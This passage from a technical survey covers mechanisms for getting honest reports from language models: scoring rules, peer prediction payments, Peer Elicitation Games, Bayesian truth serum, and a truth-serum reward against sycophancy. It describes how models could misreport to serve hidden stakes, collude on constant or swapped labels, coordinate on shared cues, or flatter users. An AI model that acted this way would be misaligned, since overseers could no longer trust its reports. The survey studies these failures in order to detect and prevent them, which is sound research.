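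The experiment used fixed predictions, so it did not test whether the payments make models predict honestly. That claim rests on the proof, which assumes that a model's only goal is its payment. A model whose goals also depend on the combined forecast, such as one that promotes a product the forecast covers, could still gain by staking heavily on a false prediction.

### A check for hidden stakes

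Before using a scheme, a designer can list every decision that depends on the report and estimate the most a model could gain from each, in units of the score. Under the quadratic rule, a total gain of 0.0025 is enough to offset the expected loss in score from exaggerating a probability by 0.05.

She can then test the model on questions with known probabilities, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with seven red balls out of ten. She asks for the probability with no threshold in the prompt, then with a benefit for reports of at least 0.75, and then with the same benefit for reports of at least 0.8. An honest model reports 0.7 each time. As in the test for risk aversion, about 30 reports under each condition should be enough to detect a shift of 0.05. On real questions, she can look for reports that cluster just above the threshold and shift when she moves it. If developers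 trained the model under one fixed threshold, the cluster may stay just above that threshold even after she removes it from the prompt, so she should also compare the model's reports with those it gave before training.

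## Binary peer prediction games between language models

Scoring rules, bonuses and audits all depend on someone eventually learning the outcome. An operator who asks two language models whether an essay is good may only be able to compare their reports with each other. Peer prediction is easiest to follow in this case, with two reporters and two labels. In the example below, each essay is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reporter gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The reporters' errors are independent, and each reporter must say "good" or "bad".

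### Paying for agreement

Under *output agreement*, each reporter scores 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. Honest reporters match when both signals are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each scores 0.68 on average. If both say "good" every time, they always match and each scores 1.

Honesty is still an equilibrium in this example. A reporter whose signal is "bad" expects an honest peer to say "bad" with probability 0.68, so saying "good" would lower its expected score. But always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and it gives reporters a score almost 50% higher than honesty does. A reporter that stays honest while its peer always says "good" scores only 0.5.

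If 90% of essays are good, honesty stops being an equilibrium. A reporter whose signal is "bad" should still believe that the essay is good with probability

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8}=0.69.$$

An honest peer will then say "good" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.62. The reporter's expected score is therefore 0.62 if it says "good" and 0.38 if it reports its signal. The scheme by Miller and colleagues avoids this problem, but only if the operator knows the prior. Two later schemes work even if the operator doesn't know the prior, as long as the reporters judge several similar items.

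### Subtracting agreement across tasks

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying reporters when their reports on the same task agree and charging them when their reports on different tasks agree. If reporter A says "good" about an essay, it gains 1 if B says "good" about that essay and loses 1 if B says "good" about some other essay. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, call this payment *correlated agreement*. The name also refers to a more general scheme, which reduces to this payment when there are two labels and the reporters' signals tend to match.

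Honest reporters match 68% of the time on the same essay but only half the time across essays, because signals about different essays are independent. They therefore earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Reporters that always say "good" match every time in both cases and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Random reporting also earns 0. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls both *uninformative strategies*.

The subtraction also restores the incentive for honesty when 90% of essays are good. An honest peer says "bad" about 26% of all essays, but about 38% of those for which the reporter's own signal is "bad". After such a signal, the reporter expects 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 from saying "bad" and 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12 from saying "good". Averaged over all signals, an honest reporter earns only 0.065, so the incentive weakens when nearly every item deserves the same label.

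Write $\pi$ for the share of good essays and $\eta$ for how much more often a reporter says "good" about a good essay than about a bad one. If both reporters judge every essay, the average payment is

$$2\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\eta_A\,\eta_B.$$

In the example, $\eta$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for an honest reporter. If A flips a random quarter of its labels, $\eta_A$ falls to 0.3 and its payment falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

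This formula comes from *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025), which uses the payment to decide which web pages a language model should summarise. A model splits a draft summary into single claims and checks whether each page supports or contradicts them. The draft used to score a page draws only on other pages, so that the page's own text does not determine the claims it is scored on. The system then drops pages that score below 0.06 and writes the summary from the rest.

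Jiang and colleagues tested the system on pools of documents written by another model. Most of the documents were reliable, but one contained a plausible falsehood and another contained hidden instructions to the summariser. On 1,100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, summaries gave the right answer 72.3% of the time, against 38.6% when the system kept only claims that most documents supported. In another test, they added four documents that contradicted every claim. These documents scored close to zero under the cross-task payment, whereas a majority-based score rewarded them and ranked the text with hidden instructions above the truthful documents.

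Because the documents were fixed scripts, this is evidence that the payment separates informative sources from uninformative ones. It is not evidence that a model would become honest to earn the payment. The cutoff also leaves some room for misreporting. With the numbers from the essay example, a source could flip up to a third of its labels and still average 0.06. Jiang and colleagues prove that the incentive becomes strict if a page's chance of inclusion rises in proportion to its score.

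Any such payment fails if the peer's report is independent of the reporter's own signal. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which is about using language models in economic theory research, describes a scheme for honest grading that failed in this way. The scheme compared each grade with a quantity constructed to be independent of the grader's own signal, so a constant report would earn at least as much as an honest one. An internal reviewer rejected the idea.

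### Multiplying two determinants

Kong's 2020 scheme starts from a table of how often each pair of reports occurs. For honest reporters in the essay example, the probabilities are as follows.

| | B says "good" | B says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "good" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| A says "bad" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The *determinant* of this table is the product of the two matching entries minus the product of the two mismatching ones, or 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If either reporter always says "good", one row or column contains only zeros, so the determinant is 0.

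The operator doesn't know the probabilities, so she splits the tasks into two groups, makes a table of report counts for each, and pays each reporter the product of the two tables' determinants. Suppose that in a group of four tasks, both reporters say "good" on two, both say "bad" on one, and A says "good" while B says "bad" on the other. The determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If the other group gives the same result, each reporter earns 4. After rescaling from counts to probabilities, honest reporters earn 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081 on average and constant reporters earn 0.

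The mechanism needs two groups of tasks because a single determinant can reward dishonesty. If B swaps its labels and A is honest, the determinant is −0.09, and A could raise it to 0.09 by swapping too. Squaring the determinant removes the sign, and the product of independent estimates from the two groups equals that square on average. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy against any peer that uses one fixed strategy, although other strategies may tie with it. Two tasks in each group are enough for two labels.

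The payment is very noisy, however. With eight tasks and honest reporters, the unscaled payment averages 1.17 but has a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the average exceeds twice its standard error only after about 40 batches of eight tasks.

### Swapped labels and shared cues

The table compares the average payments in the essay example. In the last row, both reporters ignore their signals and base their reports on something they can both see, such as whether the essay has an even number of words.

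| Strategies | Agreement | Minus cross-task agreement | Product of determinants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.0081 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One honest, one always "good" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap the labels | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.0081 |
| One honest, one swaps | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.0081 |
| Both follow a shared cue | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

When both reporters swap the labels, they still agree and disagree on the same essays. The operator sees the same reports that honest reporters would give if the good and bad essays had changed places, and she can't distinguish the two cases from the reports alone. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a large class of schemes can't avoid this conspiracy. The determinant payment doesn't even penalise a reporter that swaps alone, because both determinants change sign and the product stays the same.

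Feng and colleagues point out that knowing which true label is more common may be enough to tell honest reports from swapped ones. This doesn't help here, because the two kinds of essay are equally common, but adding a few essays of known quality does help. With 11 such essays, an honest reporter will label most of them correctly about 99% of the time.

A shared cue is more serious because labeling by it scores higher than honesty under all three schemes. The proofs don't cover this case because in the standard model, which *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) sets out, a reporter applies the same strategy to every task and its label can depend only on its private signal. Two language models that read the same text share many cues besides its quality, and they may rely on one without planning to collude. If training has given them the same mistaken idea of a good essay, the effect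 on their scores is similar.

### Squeezing a graded belief into two labels

A model that reads an essay forms a finer impression than "good" or "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies reporters who have such graded signals but only two labels. In its main example, each essay's quality is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each reporter sees the quality plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. The operator announces a threshold, and reporters should say "good" if their signal is above it.

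Suppose she sets the threshold at 1, which about 24% of signals exceed. A reporter with a signal of 1.05 should say "good". But its best guess of the essay's quality is only half its signal, because unusually high signals are partly luck, so it expects its peer to say "good" with a probability of only 0.35. Under output agreement, its expected payment is therefore higher if it says "bad". If everyone else uses a threshold of 1, its best threshold is 2. As others adjust too, the threshold keeps rising until everybody always says "bad". Frongillo and colleagues show that a threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small error makes the threshold drift further from 0, upwards or downwards.

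The cross-task payment has the opposite effect. The reporter gains by saying "good" because the 0.35 chance that its peer says "good" about this essay is higher than the peer's overall rate of 0.24. It would gain even with a signal of 0.3, since its best threshold is about 0.27. The reporters' thresholds settle at 0, where each says "good" about half of all essays. This equilibrium is stable and informative, but the operator can't choose what "good" means, so half of the essays would pass even if she wanted to pass only excellent ones. The determinant payment has the same equilibria in this example.

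An instruction such as "say 'correct' only if you are at least 90% sure" may therefore conflict with the payment, even if the payment is called truthful for yes/no signals. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more labels, such as low, medium and high, which the operator then combines into two. With a suitable version of correlated agreement, this gives the operator more stable thresholds to choose from.

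### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies the determinant payment to language models that judge another model's answers. It responds to the earlier *consensus game*, which rewards an answering model and a single judge for agreeing, so the judge can gain by calling a wrong answer correct.

A Peer Elicitation Game has a *generator*, which answers questions, and several *discriminators*, which label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". In the experiments, the generator was Qwen2.5-7B. The three discriminators were another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, and DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter chat model.

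Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The generator answers a batch of eight questions.
2. Each discriminator labels every answer.
3. A program splits the batch into two groups, makes a table of counts for each pair of discriminators in each group, and multiplies the two determinants. A discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over its peers.
4. The program adjusts each discriminator's probabilities to raise its payment.
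5. The majority label becomes the target for the generator, which earns a reward when its answer fits that label.

The adjustment in the fourth step uses *mirror descent*, a method for improving a probability distribution in small steps. If $q(v)$ is the probability that a discriminator gives label $v$ to an answer, and $u$ is its expected payment, the new probability is

$$q_{\text{new}}(v)\;\propto\; q(v)\,\exp\!\left[\lambda\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial q(v)}\right],$$

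where $\lambda$ is the step size, 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose a discriminator says "correct" with probability 0.4, and the slope for "correct" exceeds the slope for "incorrect" by 2. One step multiplies the odds on "correct" by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. If the slopes stayed the same for all ten steps used in the experiments, the probability would reach 0.83.

Chen and colleagues prove three results. First, honesty is a dominant strategy for the discriminators when there are at least two of them and at least four tasks. The proof assumes that the tasks are similar, that each discriminator uses one strategy for all of them, and that the discriminators' errors are independent. Second, a discriminator's average *regret* per round, which is how much more it would have earned per round with the best fixed policy, shrinks towards zero. Third, the discriminators' policies converge to a unique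 honest equilibrium if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

The last result needs a restriction because the game as a whole has several equilibria. If every discriminator always says "correct", all the determinants are zero and no discriminator can gain by changing alone. If they all swap the labels, that is also an equilibrium. In the theory, policies are therefore kept close to a truthful reference policy, near which the payments are assumed to be well behaved. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to be truthful, but their experiments used ordinary released models and a fixed step size.

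The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. ARC contains school science questions, divided into an easy and a hard set. The methods used for comparison include the consensus game and two ways of ranking answers by the models' own probabilities.

| Benchmark | Best discriminator alone, before | Majority vote, before | Best rival method | Majority vote, after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
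| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 84.2 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 9.2 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The game beat the best rival method by 3 to 11 percentage points. Part of this margin arises because the rival methods also relied on a majority vote, in which two weak models could outvote a strong one. On the first three benchmarks, the strongest discriminator alone did better than any rival method. The game beat the best single discriminator by 1 to 8 points. On GPQA, even the improved accuracy is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

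### Whether the discriminators chose honesty

The prompt asked each discriminator whether an answer was correct and told it to reply only "A" or "B". It didn't mention payment or peers, so the models could not have responded to the incentive by reasoning about it. The updates were apparently made by a program that adjusted stored probabilities without running the models again. Extracting a model's initial probabilities took about ten minutes per 1,000 questions on a powerful graphics processor, while the updates for every dataset took under 20 seconds on a much older one.

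If a peer labels an answer "correct", a discriminator that changes its own label from "incorrect" to "correct" raises the determinant for that answer's group by the number of the group's other answers that the peer called "incorrect". If the peer labels the answer "incorrect", the same change lowers the determinant by the number of the group's other answers that the peer called "correct". So as long as the other group's determinant is positive, the update pulls a discriminator towards its peer's label on each answer separately.

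The proof covers a different game, in which a discriminator chooses a single rule for turning its signal into a label. A policy that can change separately for every answer can match its peers without using its own signal. The determinant is then largest, at 0.25, when the reports agree perfectly and half the answers are in each class. Honest reports in the essay example give 0.09.

The discriminators' individual results look like this kind of imitation.

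| Discriminator | ARC-Challenge, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9%, 85.0% | 62.7%, 68.2% |
| R1-trained Qwen | 57.2%, 86.2% | 42.4%, 69.0% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 59.8%, 86.0% | 46.2%, 68.7% |

Three models whose accuracy had differed by more than 20 points ended up within about one point of one another. A discriminator that honestly reports a signal yielding 57% accuracy will stay at 57%. A jump to 86% means either that its first answers left out most of the information it had, or that it took information from its peers. The second explanation is simpler, because the update directly transfers information between models. All three finished above the strongest model's starting accuracy, so they didn't merely copy it. Pooling the three models' probabilities can produce such a gain, and a comparison with their plain average would show how much the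 determinant payment contributes.

A sample batch in the paper shows that discriminators can end up giving every answer the same label. The batch has eight ARC-Challenge answers, six of which were right. Before the updates, all three discriminators gave a mixture of labels, and the majority was right about five answers. Afterwards, two discriminators labelled all eight "correct", and the majority was right about six, though it got one answer wrong that it had judged correctly before. If the program had computed the payment from these final labels, every determinant would have been zero, because each pair includes at least one discriminator with constant labels. One batch is weak evidence about the rest, and a good judge might also call eight answers correct when six are. But anyone using the method should check how often each discriminator gives the same label throughout a batch.

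Peer Elicitation Games may be a useful way to combine several models' judgements. The accuracy figures support that use, but they don't show that rewarding a model makes it honest.

### Reporters that learn from their payments

The regret bound doesn't guarantee honesty, because two reporters can have almost no regret and still never use their signals, even under a payment that makes honesty an equilibrium. Feng and colleagues prove this for every scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports. In their counterexample, two reporters agree in advance on a sequence of "good" and "bad" that ignores the essays, chosen so that neither would have earned noticeably more by sticking to any single strategy.

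Feng and colleagues also have a positive result for simpler learners, which choose among four strategies (honest, swapped, always "good" and always "bad") based on what each would have earned so far. Suppose the peer is honest and the reporter chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the total that strategy would have earned. Under correlated agreement, honesty earns 0.18 per task in the essay example, the constant strategies earn 0, and swapping earns −0.18. After 20 tasks, the reporter will typically be honest about 95% of the time.

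Once two such reporters have both earned more from honesty, each chooses it more often, which further increases the other's reward for honesty. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rule, both end up honest or both end up swapping, and they count either outcome as success. If the reporters start without a preference, the two outcomes are about equally likely by symmetry. Language models would start with a preference, since they have already learned what words like "good" mean.

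Correlated agreement also lets a reporter switch from the uninformative equilibrium to honesty without losing reward, because all four strategies earn 0 when the peer always says "good". Under output agreement, a reporter with the same peer would earn 0.5 by being honest and 1 by always saying "good", so learning reinforces the constant report. Frongillo and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Shnayder and co-workers that suggest the same.

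Mirror descent in Peer Elicitation Games belongs to a similar family of learning rules. But the positive result concerns correlated agreement and a choice among four fixed strategies, so it doesn't apply to a program that adjusts each answer's label separately.

### How readily models find a shared answer

Models gain from giving a constant report only if both choose the same one. The online post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a small test of whether models can do this. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each received 75 short prompts and could not communicate. Each model was told that other models would receive the same prompt, and that it would earn one point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

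Each model could score up to 4 points per prompt, one for each other model it matched. GPT-5 averaged 1.84 and Gemini 1.64, with the others in between, so on average two models matched on about 43% of prompts. All five chose 7 as "a number between 1 and 10" and, more surprisingly, "pond" as "a minor lake". They matched less often on open-ended prompts, and Grok answered "Grok" when asked for "an AI model".

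The test had no condition without points, so it can't distinguish deliberate coordination from shared habits. If most models name 7 anyway, their answers will match without any attempt to coordinate. The author does quote reasoning in which Claude looks for a "Schelling point", an answer that people settle on without communicating because it stands out, so at least one model reasoned about the task as a coordination game. The prompts also allowed almost any answer, whereas a peer prediction game offers two labels, one of which may stand out. Coordinating on "good" should therefore be much easier than coordinating on the name of an island.

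The models in this test had no private signal, so their answers show that models can often find a common answer, but not that they would ignore evidence to give it. A model told about output agreement may still look for the obvious answer instead of reporting what it saw, because the payment rule is almost the same as the instructions in this test.

### A test with assigned signals

A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment in which prompted models receive private signals and play binary peer prediction games. Such an experiment would be easy to run, because the experimenter can assign the signals and so knows what an honest report would be.

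The prompt could state that 50% or 90% of items are good, that a detector is right 80% of the time, and that this model's detector reads "bad". It would add that another model has its own detector and must also say "good" or "bad". The payment would be nothing, a fixed amount, or set by one of three rules: output agreement, correlated agreement, or the determinant payment. The experimenter would record how often the model says "good" after each reading.

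| Behaviour | Says "good" after "good" | Says "good" after "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | 0% |
| Always "good" | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped labels | 0% | 100% |
| Random or following a cue | Same rate | Same rate |

The most informative case is a "bad" reading when 90% of items are good. A model that expects honest peers and maximises its payment will report "good" under output agreement, where it expects to gain 0.23 more than by reporting "bad", and will report "bad" under correlated agreement. An honest model that ignores payment will report "bad" under both. With 100 reports in each condition, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. The experimenter can assign "bad" readings directly, because a detector would produce them for only 26% of items.

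With an even prior, the best report under output agreement depends on what the model expects from its peer. The experimenter could tell the model in one version of the prompt that the peer has followed its detector so far, and in another that the peer has said "good" every time. A model that is honest with the first peer and always says "good" with the second is responding to the payment. The experimenter should also ask the model separately which report earns more, as in the test of scoring rules.

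Repeated play would show whether the models drift toward reporting "good" after "bad" readings. Each model could see the reports and payments from the last 50 rounds. In another condition, the models could exchange one message before they start. A proposal to always say "good" would be direct evidence of collusion, though the models might reach the same result without proposing it. To test whether the models rely on shared cues, the experimenter could show both of them the same irrelevant item number. If their reports depended on whether the number was odd or even, the reports would match each other well but have no relation to the detectors.

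Finally, some runs should replace "good" and "bad" with arbitrary labels, such as "X" for one reading and "Z" for the other. Swapping ordinary words means saying something false, which a model may avoid out of habit. That habit would have less effect with arbitrary labels, so repeated play under correlated agreement could lead two models to either honest or swapped reports. The payments would be the same in both cases, but experimenters could distinguish them by comparing the reports with the assigned signals.

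## Bayesian truth serum with language models

Correlated agreement and the determinant payment need several similar tasks, but the Bayesian truth serum can score a single question. It instead needs many reporters, who each give an answer and a forecast of how the others will answer.

Suppose 60% of reporters answer A and 40% answer B, although everyone forecast a split of 75% to 25%. Each reporter who answered A earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and each who answered B earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. B pays better, although most reporters chose A, because B turned out to be more common than forecast. This part of the payment is the *information score*. The scheme adds a *forecast score*, which is highest when a reporter forecasts the actual shares. A reporter who answers $k$ and forecasts a share $y_j$ for each answer $j$ earns a total of

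$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\,\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the actual share of answer $j$ and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for it. The forecast score is the logarithmic rule, shifted so that a perfect forecast earns 0. In the example, forecasting 75% costs each reporter 0.05, so the totals are −0.28 for A and 0.42 for B. Averaged over all reporters, these come to zero, as they always do when the two parts have equal weight.

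### Why the honest answer pays

When 90% of essays are good and each reporter's signal is right 80% of the time, a reporter whose signal is "bad" does better under output agreement by saying "good". Under the truth serum, she does better by saying "bad".

If everyone is honest, a reporter with a "good" signal forecasts that 78% of the others will say "good", and one with a "bad" signal forecasts 62%. The table shows the score each answer then earns in a large group.

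| | Essay is good | Essay is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "good" | 80% | 20% |
| Mean forecast for "good" | 75% | 65% |
| Information score for "good" | 0.07 | −1.17 |
| Information score for "bad" | −0.19 | 0.85 |

After a "bad" signal, she still puts the probability that the essay is good at 0.69. She scores 0.69 × (−0.19) + 0.31 × 0.85 = 0.13 on average if she says "bad", and −0.31 if she says "good". She expects most others to say "good", but fewer than they predicted, because they don't all have her evidence. The operator doesn't need to know that 90% of essays are good, because the forecasts supply that information.

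The proof requires a large group, because in a small one a reporter's own answer noticeably changes the shares that determine her score. How large the group must be depends on the prior, which the operator doesn't know. The reporters must also share that prior, and their signals must be independent given the truth. If they all read the same misleading review, for example, a reporter will misjudge what her own signal implies about the others' signals.

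There are other equilibria, such as everyone saying "good" and forecasting that 100% will say "good", which earns everyone 0. Honest reporters' total scores also average 0, so a group gains neither by colluding nor by being honest. On the information score alone, honest reporters average 0.06 in the essay example. Prelec showed that no other equilibrium earns more on this score, though one in which everyone swaps the labels earns the same.

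### Choosing an answer instead of paying for one

The same two reports can also be used to choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more common than people predict. Its example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the correct answer is no, and 90% when it is yes. People know these two figures but not which case they are in, so their forecasts of the share saying yes lie between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less common than predicted, and the rule correctly selects "no".

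Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where forecasts on most questions were close to an even split and the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. The art questions show the kind of error the rule corrects. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each of them leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, while the majority had only a 10% chance.

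This rule doesn't pay respondents, but Prelec and colleagues suggest adding truth-serum payments when respondents might submit false forecasts to help their favourite answer win. Research on language models often fails to distinguish whether the payment makes a model report honestly from whether the rule finds the right answer among reports that nobody had a reason to distort. A test of accuracy measures only the latter.

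An early study, Goel's *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), borrowed the idea behind Bayesian truth serum without using forecasts or payments. It took the probability a model gave to an answer after reading the question and divided it by the answer's probability after a bare question mark. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio favours "The Hague" over "Amsterdam" as the seat of the Dutch government, since Amsterdam is a likely word in any context. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B from 34% to 58%. Much of the gain seems to come from correcting for the length of the answers, because adjusting the original probabilities for length gave 54%. On questions about logical falsehoods, the ratio lowered accuracy from 86% to 29%. Goel notes that incentive theory doesn't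 carry over directly to a trained model, which can't be assumed to hold beliefs and misreport them strategically.

### Four models reviewing code

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, ICML 2026) used the truth serum to combine the verdicts of four language models on 871 code-review items. Every variant of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, and the surprisingly popular rule was also less accurate. A smaller test on 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge showed the same pattern.

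The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039, depending on the variant) but may come from very few items. An exact paired test gives these p-values when two methods differ in correctness on six, eight or nine items and one method is right on all of them. If that happened here, the truth serum rarely changed whether the verdict was right, and each such change made a correct verdict wrong.

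The truth serum's calibration error was 21% to 32% lower than that of majority vote. Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. For example, if unanimous verdicts are right only 90% of the time, a method that gives them 92% confidence has a much smaller calibration error than one that treats them as certain, even if it gets one more verdict wrong. Liu attributes both results to the same shrinking of extreme scores, and recommends the truth serum for estimating confidence, not for replacing the vote. Liu also attributes the loss of accuracy partly to the models' shared training data, which makes their errors dependent, and partly to stated confidences that don't behave like coherent probabilities.

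### Why models that agree should count for more

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Majority Voting*, first posted in October 2025, why the surprisingly popular rule can lose to majority vote even when the models' errors are independent. They calculate the forecasts from a large set of questions, using how often one model gives each answer when another model gives a particular answer, instead of asking the models to forecast. They also shuffle the answer labels on every question, so that every label is equally likely to be right.

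With two options, the rule then amounts to a weighted vote. If $c_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which models $i$ and $j$ agree, and there are $N$ models, the vote of model $j$ has a weight of

$$1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}(2c_{ij}-1).$$

The rule gives less weight to models that agree more with the others. If errors are independent given the right answer and every model does at least as well as chance, the models that agree most with the others are the most accurate, so the rule gives the most accurate models the least weight.

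Ai and colleagues propose the *inverse surprisingly popular* rule, which replaces each forecast with the one that would have followed from a different answer. With two options, this changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus. In their example, two models are always right and two always guess. The accurate models agree with each other on every question and with the guessers on half, so their votes have a weight of 2/3 under the original rule and 4/3 under the inverse, while the guessers' votes have a weight of 1 under both. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The original rule then picks the wrong answer, which makes its overall accuracy 75%. The inverse picks the right answer, for an accuracy of 100%, and majority vote picks at random, for 87.5%.

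A rule's *advantage* is the number of votes for the right answer minus the number expected under that rule. Ai and colleagues prove that the expected advantage is at least as large for the inverse rule as for majority vote, and at least as large for majority vote as for the original rule. This is weaker than a proof about accuracy, because when there are two options and all the models are equally accurate, the three rules have different advantages but always select the same answer.

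In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the original rule was right on 79.9% of questions, majority vote on 85.1%, the best single model on 90.3% and the inverse rule on 90.5%. With these accuracies, the rules can differ only when the vote splits two against two, which should happen on about 21% of questions. The inverse rule's advantage over the other two rules therefore comes entirely from breaking ties well.

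The tests on real data combined answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses, and the task in the ARMMAN data is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers. For the *estimated weights* in the table, each model's vote is weighted by $\ln[(K-1)x/(1-x)]$, where $K$ is the number of options and $x$ is the model's accuracy, estimated by treating the inverse rule's answers as correct.

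| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority vote are small but consistent. Over 16 combinations of models on all three datasets, the inverse rule beat majority vote in about 96% of cases. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right on 17.2%, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the estimated weights on 24.8%. With two options, the inverse rule's weights lie between 1 and 2, so one model can never outvote two others. The estimated weights let a strong model outvote two weaker ones, since a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and a model with 60% accuracy gets 0.41.

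The independence assumption matters more for the inverse rule than for majority vote. If two models agree because they share a misconception, the inverse rule rewards them for it.

These results don't settle how well the original rule would work if models stated their own forecasts. A model may be able to answer that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania and also predict that many people would say Philadelphia. With people, the rule relies on this kind of knowledge about a particular question, which a forecast calculated from average agreement over thousands of questions can't contain.

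### A training reward against sycophancy

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) is closer to the question of honesty because it uses the truth-serum score as a training reward. It aims to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answer to what the user seems to believe. Each training prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion about it. The model writes 64 responses, each with some reasoning, an answer and a forecast from 0 to 100. A program scores each response against the others in the group, and GRPO updates the weights, all without using the correct answer.

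The theory treats the 64 responses as 64 reporters. Each has a private signal, drawn at random from what the model would answer without pressure. With a certain probability, a response ignores its signal and repeats the user's opinion. The paper proves three results under these assumptions:

1. Whatever answer a response gives, its best forecast is its honest expectation of the group's answers. A response that maximises its reward can therefore distort only its answer.
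2. In a large enough group, a response that repeats the user's opinion earns less on average than one that reports its signal. This is true whether the rest of the group is honest or partly sycophantic.
3. In the limit of a very large group, no shared rule for turning signals into answers earns a higher information score than honesty. Always giving the same answer earns 0, and always giving the opposite of the signal earns as much as honesty.

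The second result depends on good forecasts. Suppose 30% of responses would say "true" without pressure, but half of all responses repeat the user's "true" regardless, so that 65% say "true". If the forecasts allow for this and average 75%, "true" scores ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14 and "false" scores ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. If they ignore the pressure and average 50%, "true" scores 0.26 and "false" scores −0.36, so training rewards sycophancy until the forecasts account for the pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues predicted a temporary rise in sycophancy for this reason and saw one in four of five runs, but they did only one run per setting, so the rise could be noise. The second result is also an average over questions, and the paper doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

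The main experiment trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without pressure fell by two percentage points. The table compares several rewards, with changes in percentage points.

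| Training reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth-serum score | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Forecast score only | −14 | +11 |
| Right answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |

With the information score alone, accurate forecasts earned no reward, and the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every question. The *peer truth serum* uses no forecasts. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger if the answer has been rare so far. If 25% of past answers to a question were "false", a match on "false" earns three times as much as a match on "true". The *robust truth serum* is a version of the Bayesian truth serum that makes honesty an equilibrium in groups as small as three, but it rewards agreement without a bonus for rare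 answers. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this bonus is what reduces sycophancy. They acknowledge that the robust version's scores are also much noisier, which could explain its failure.

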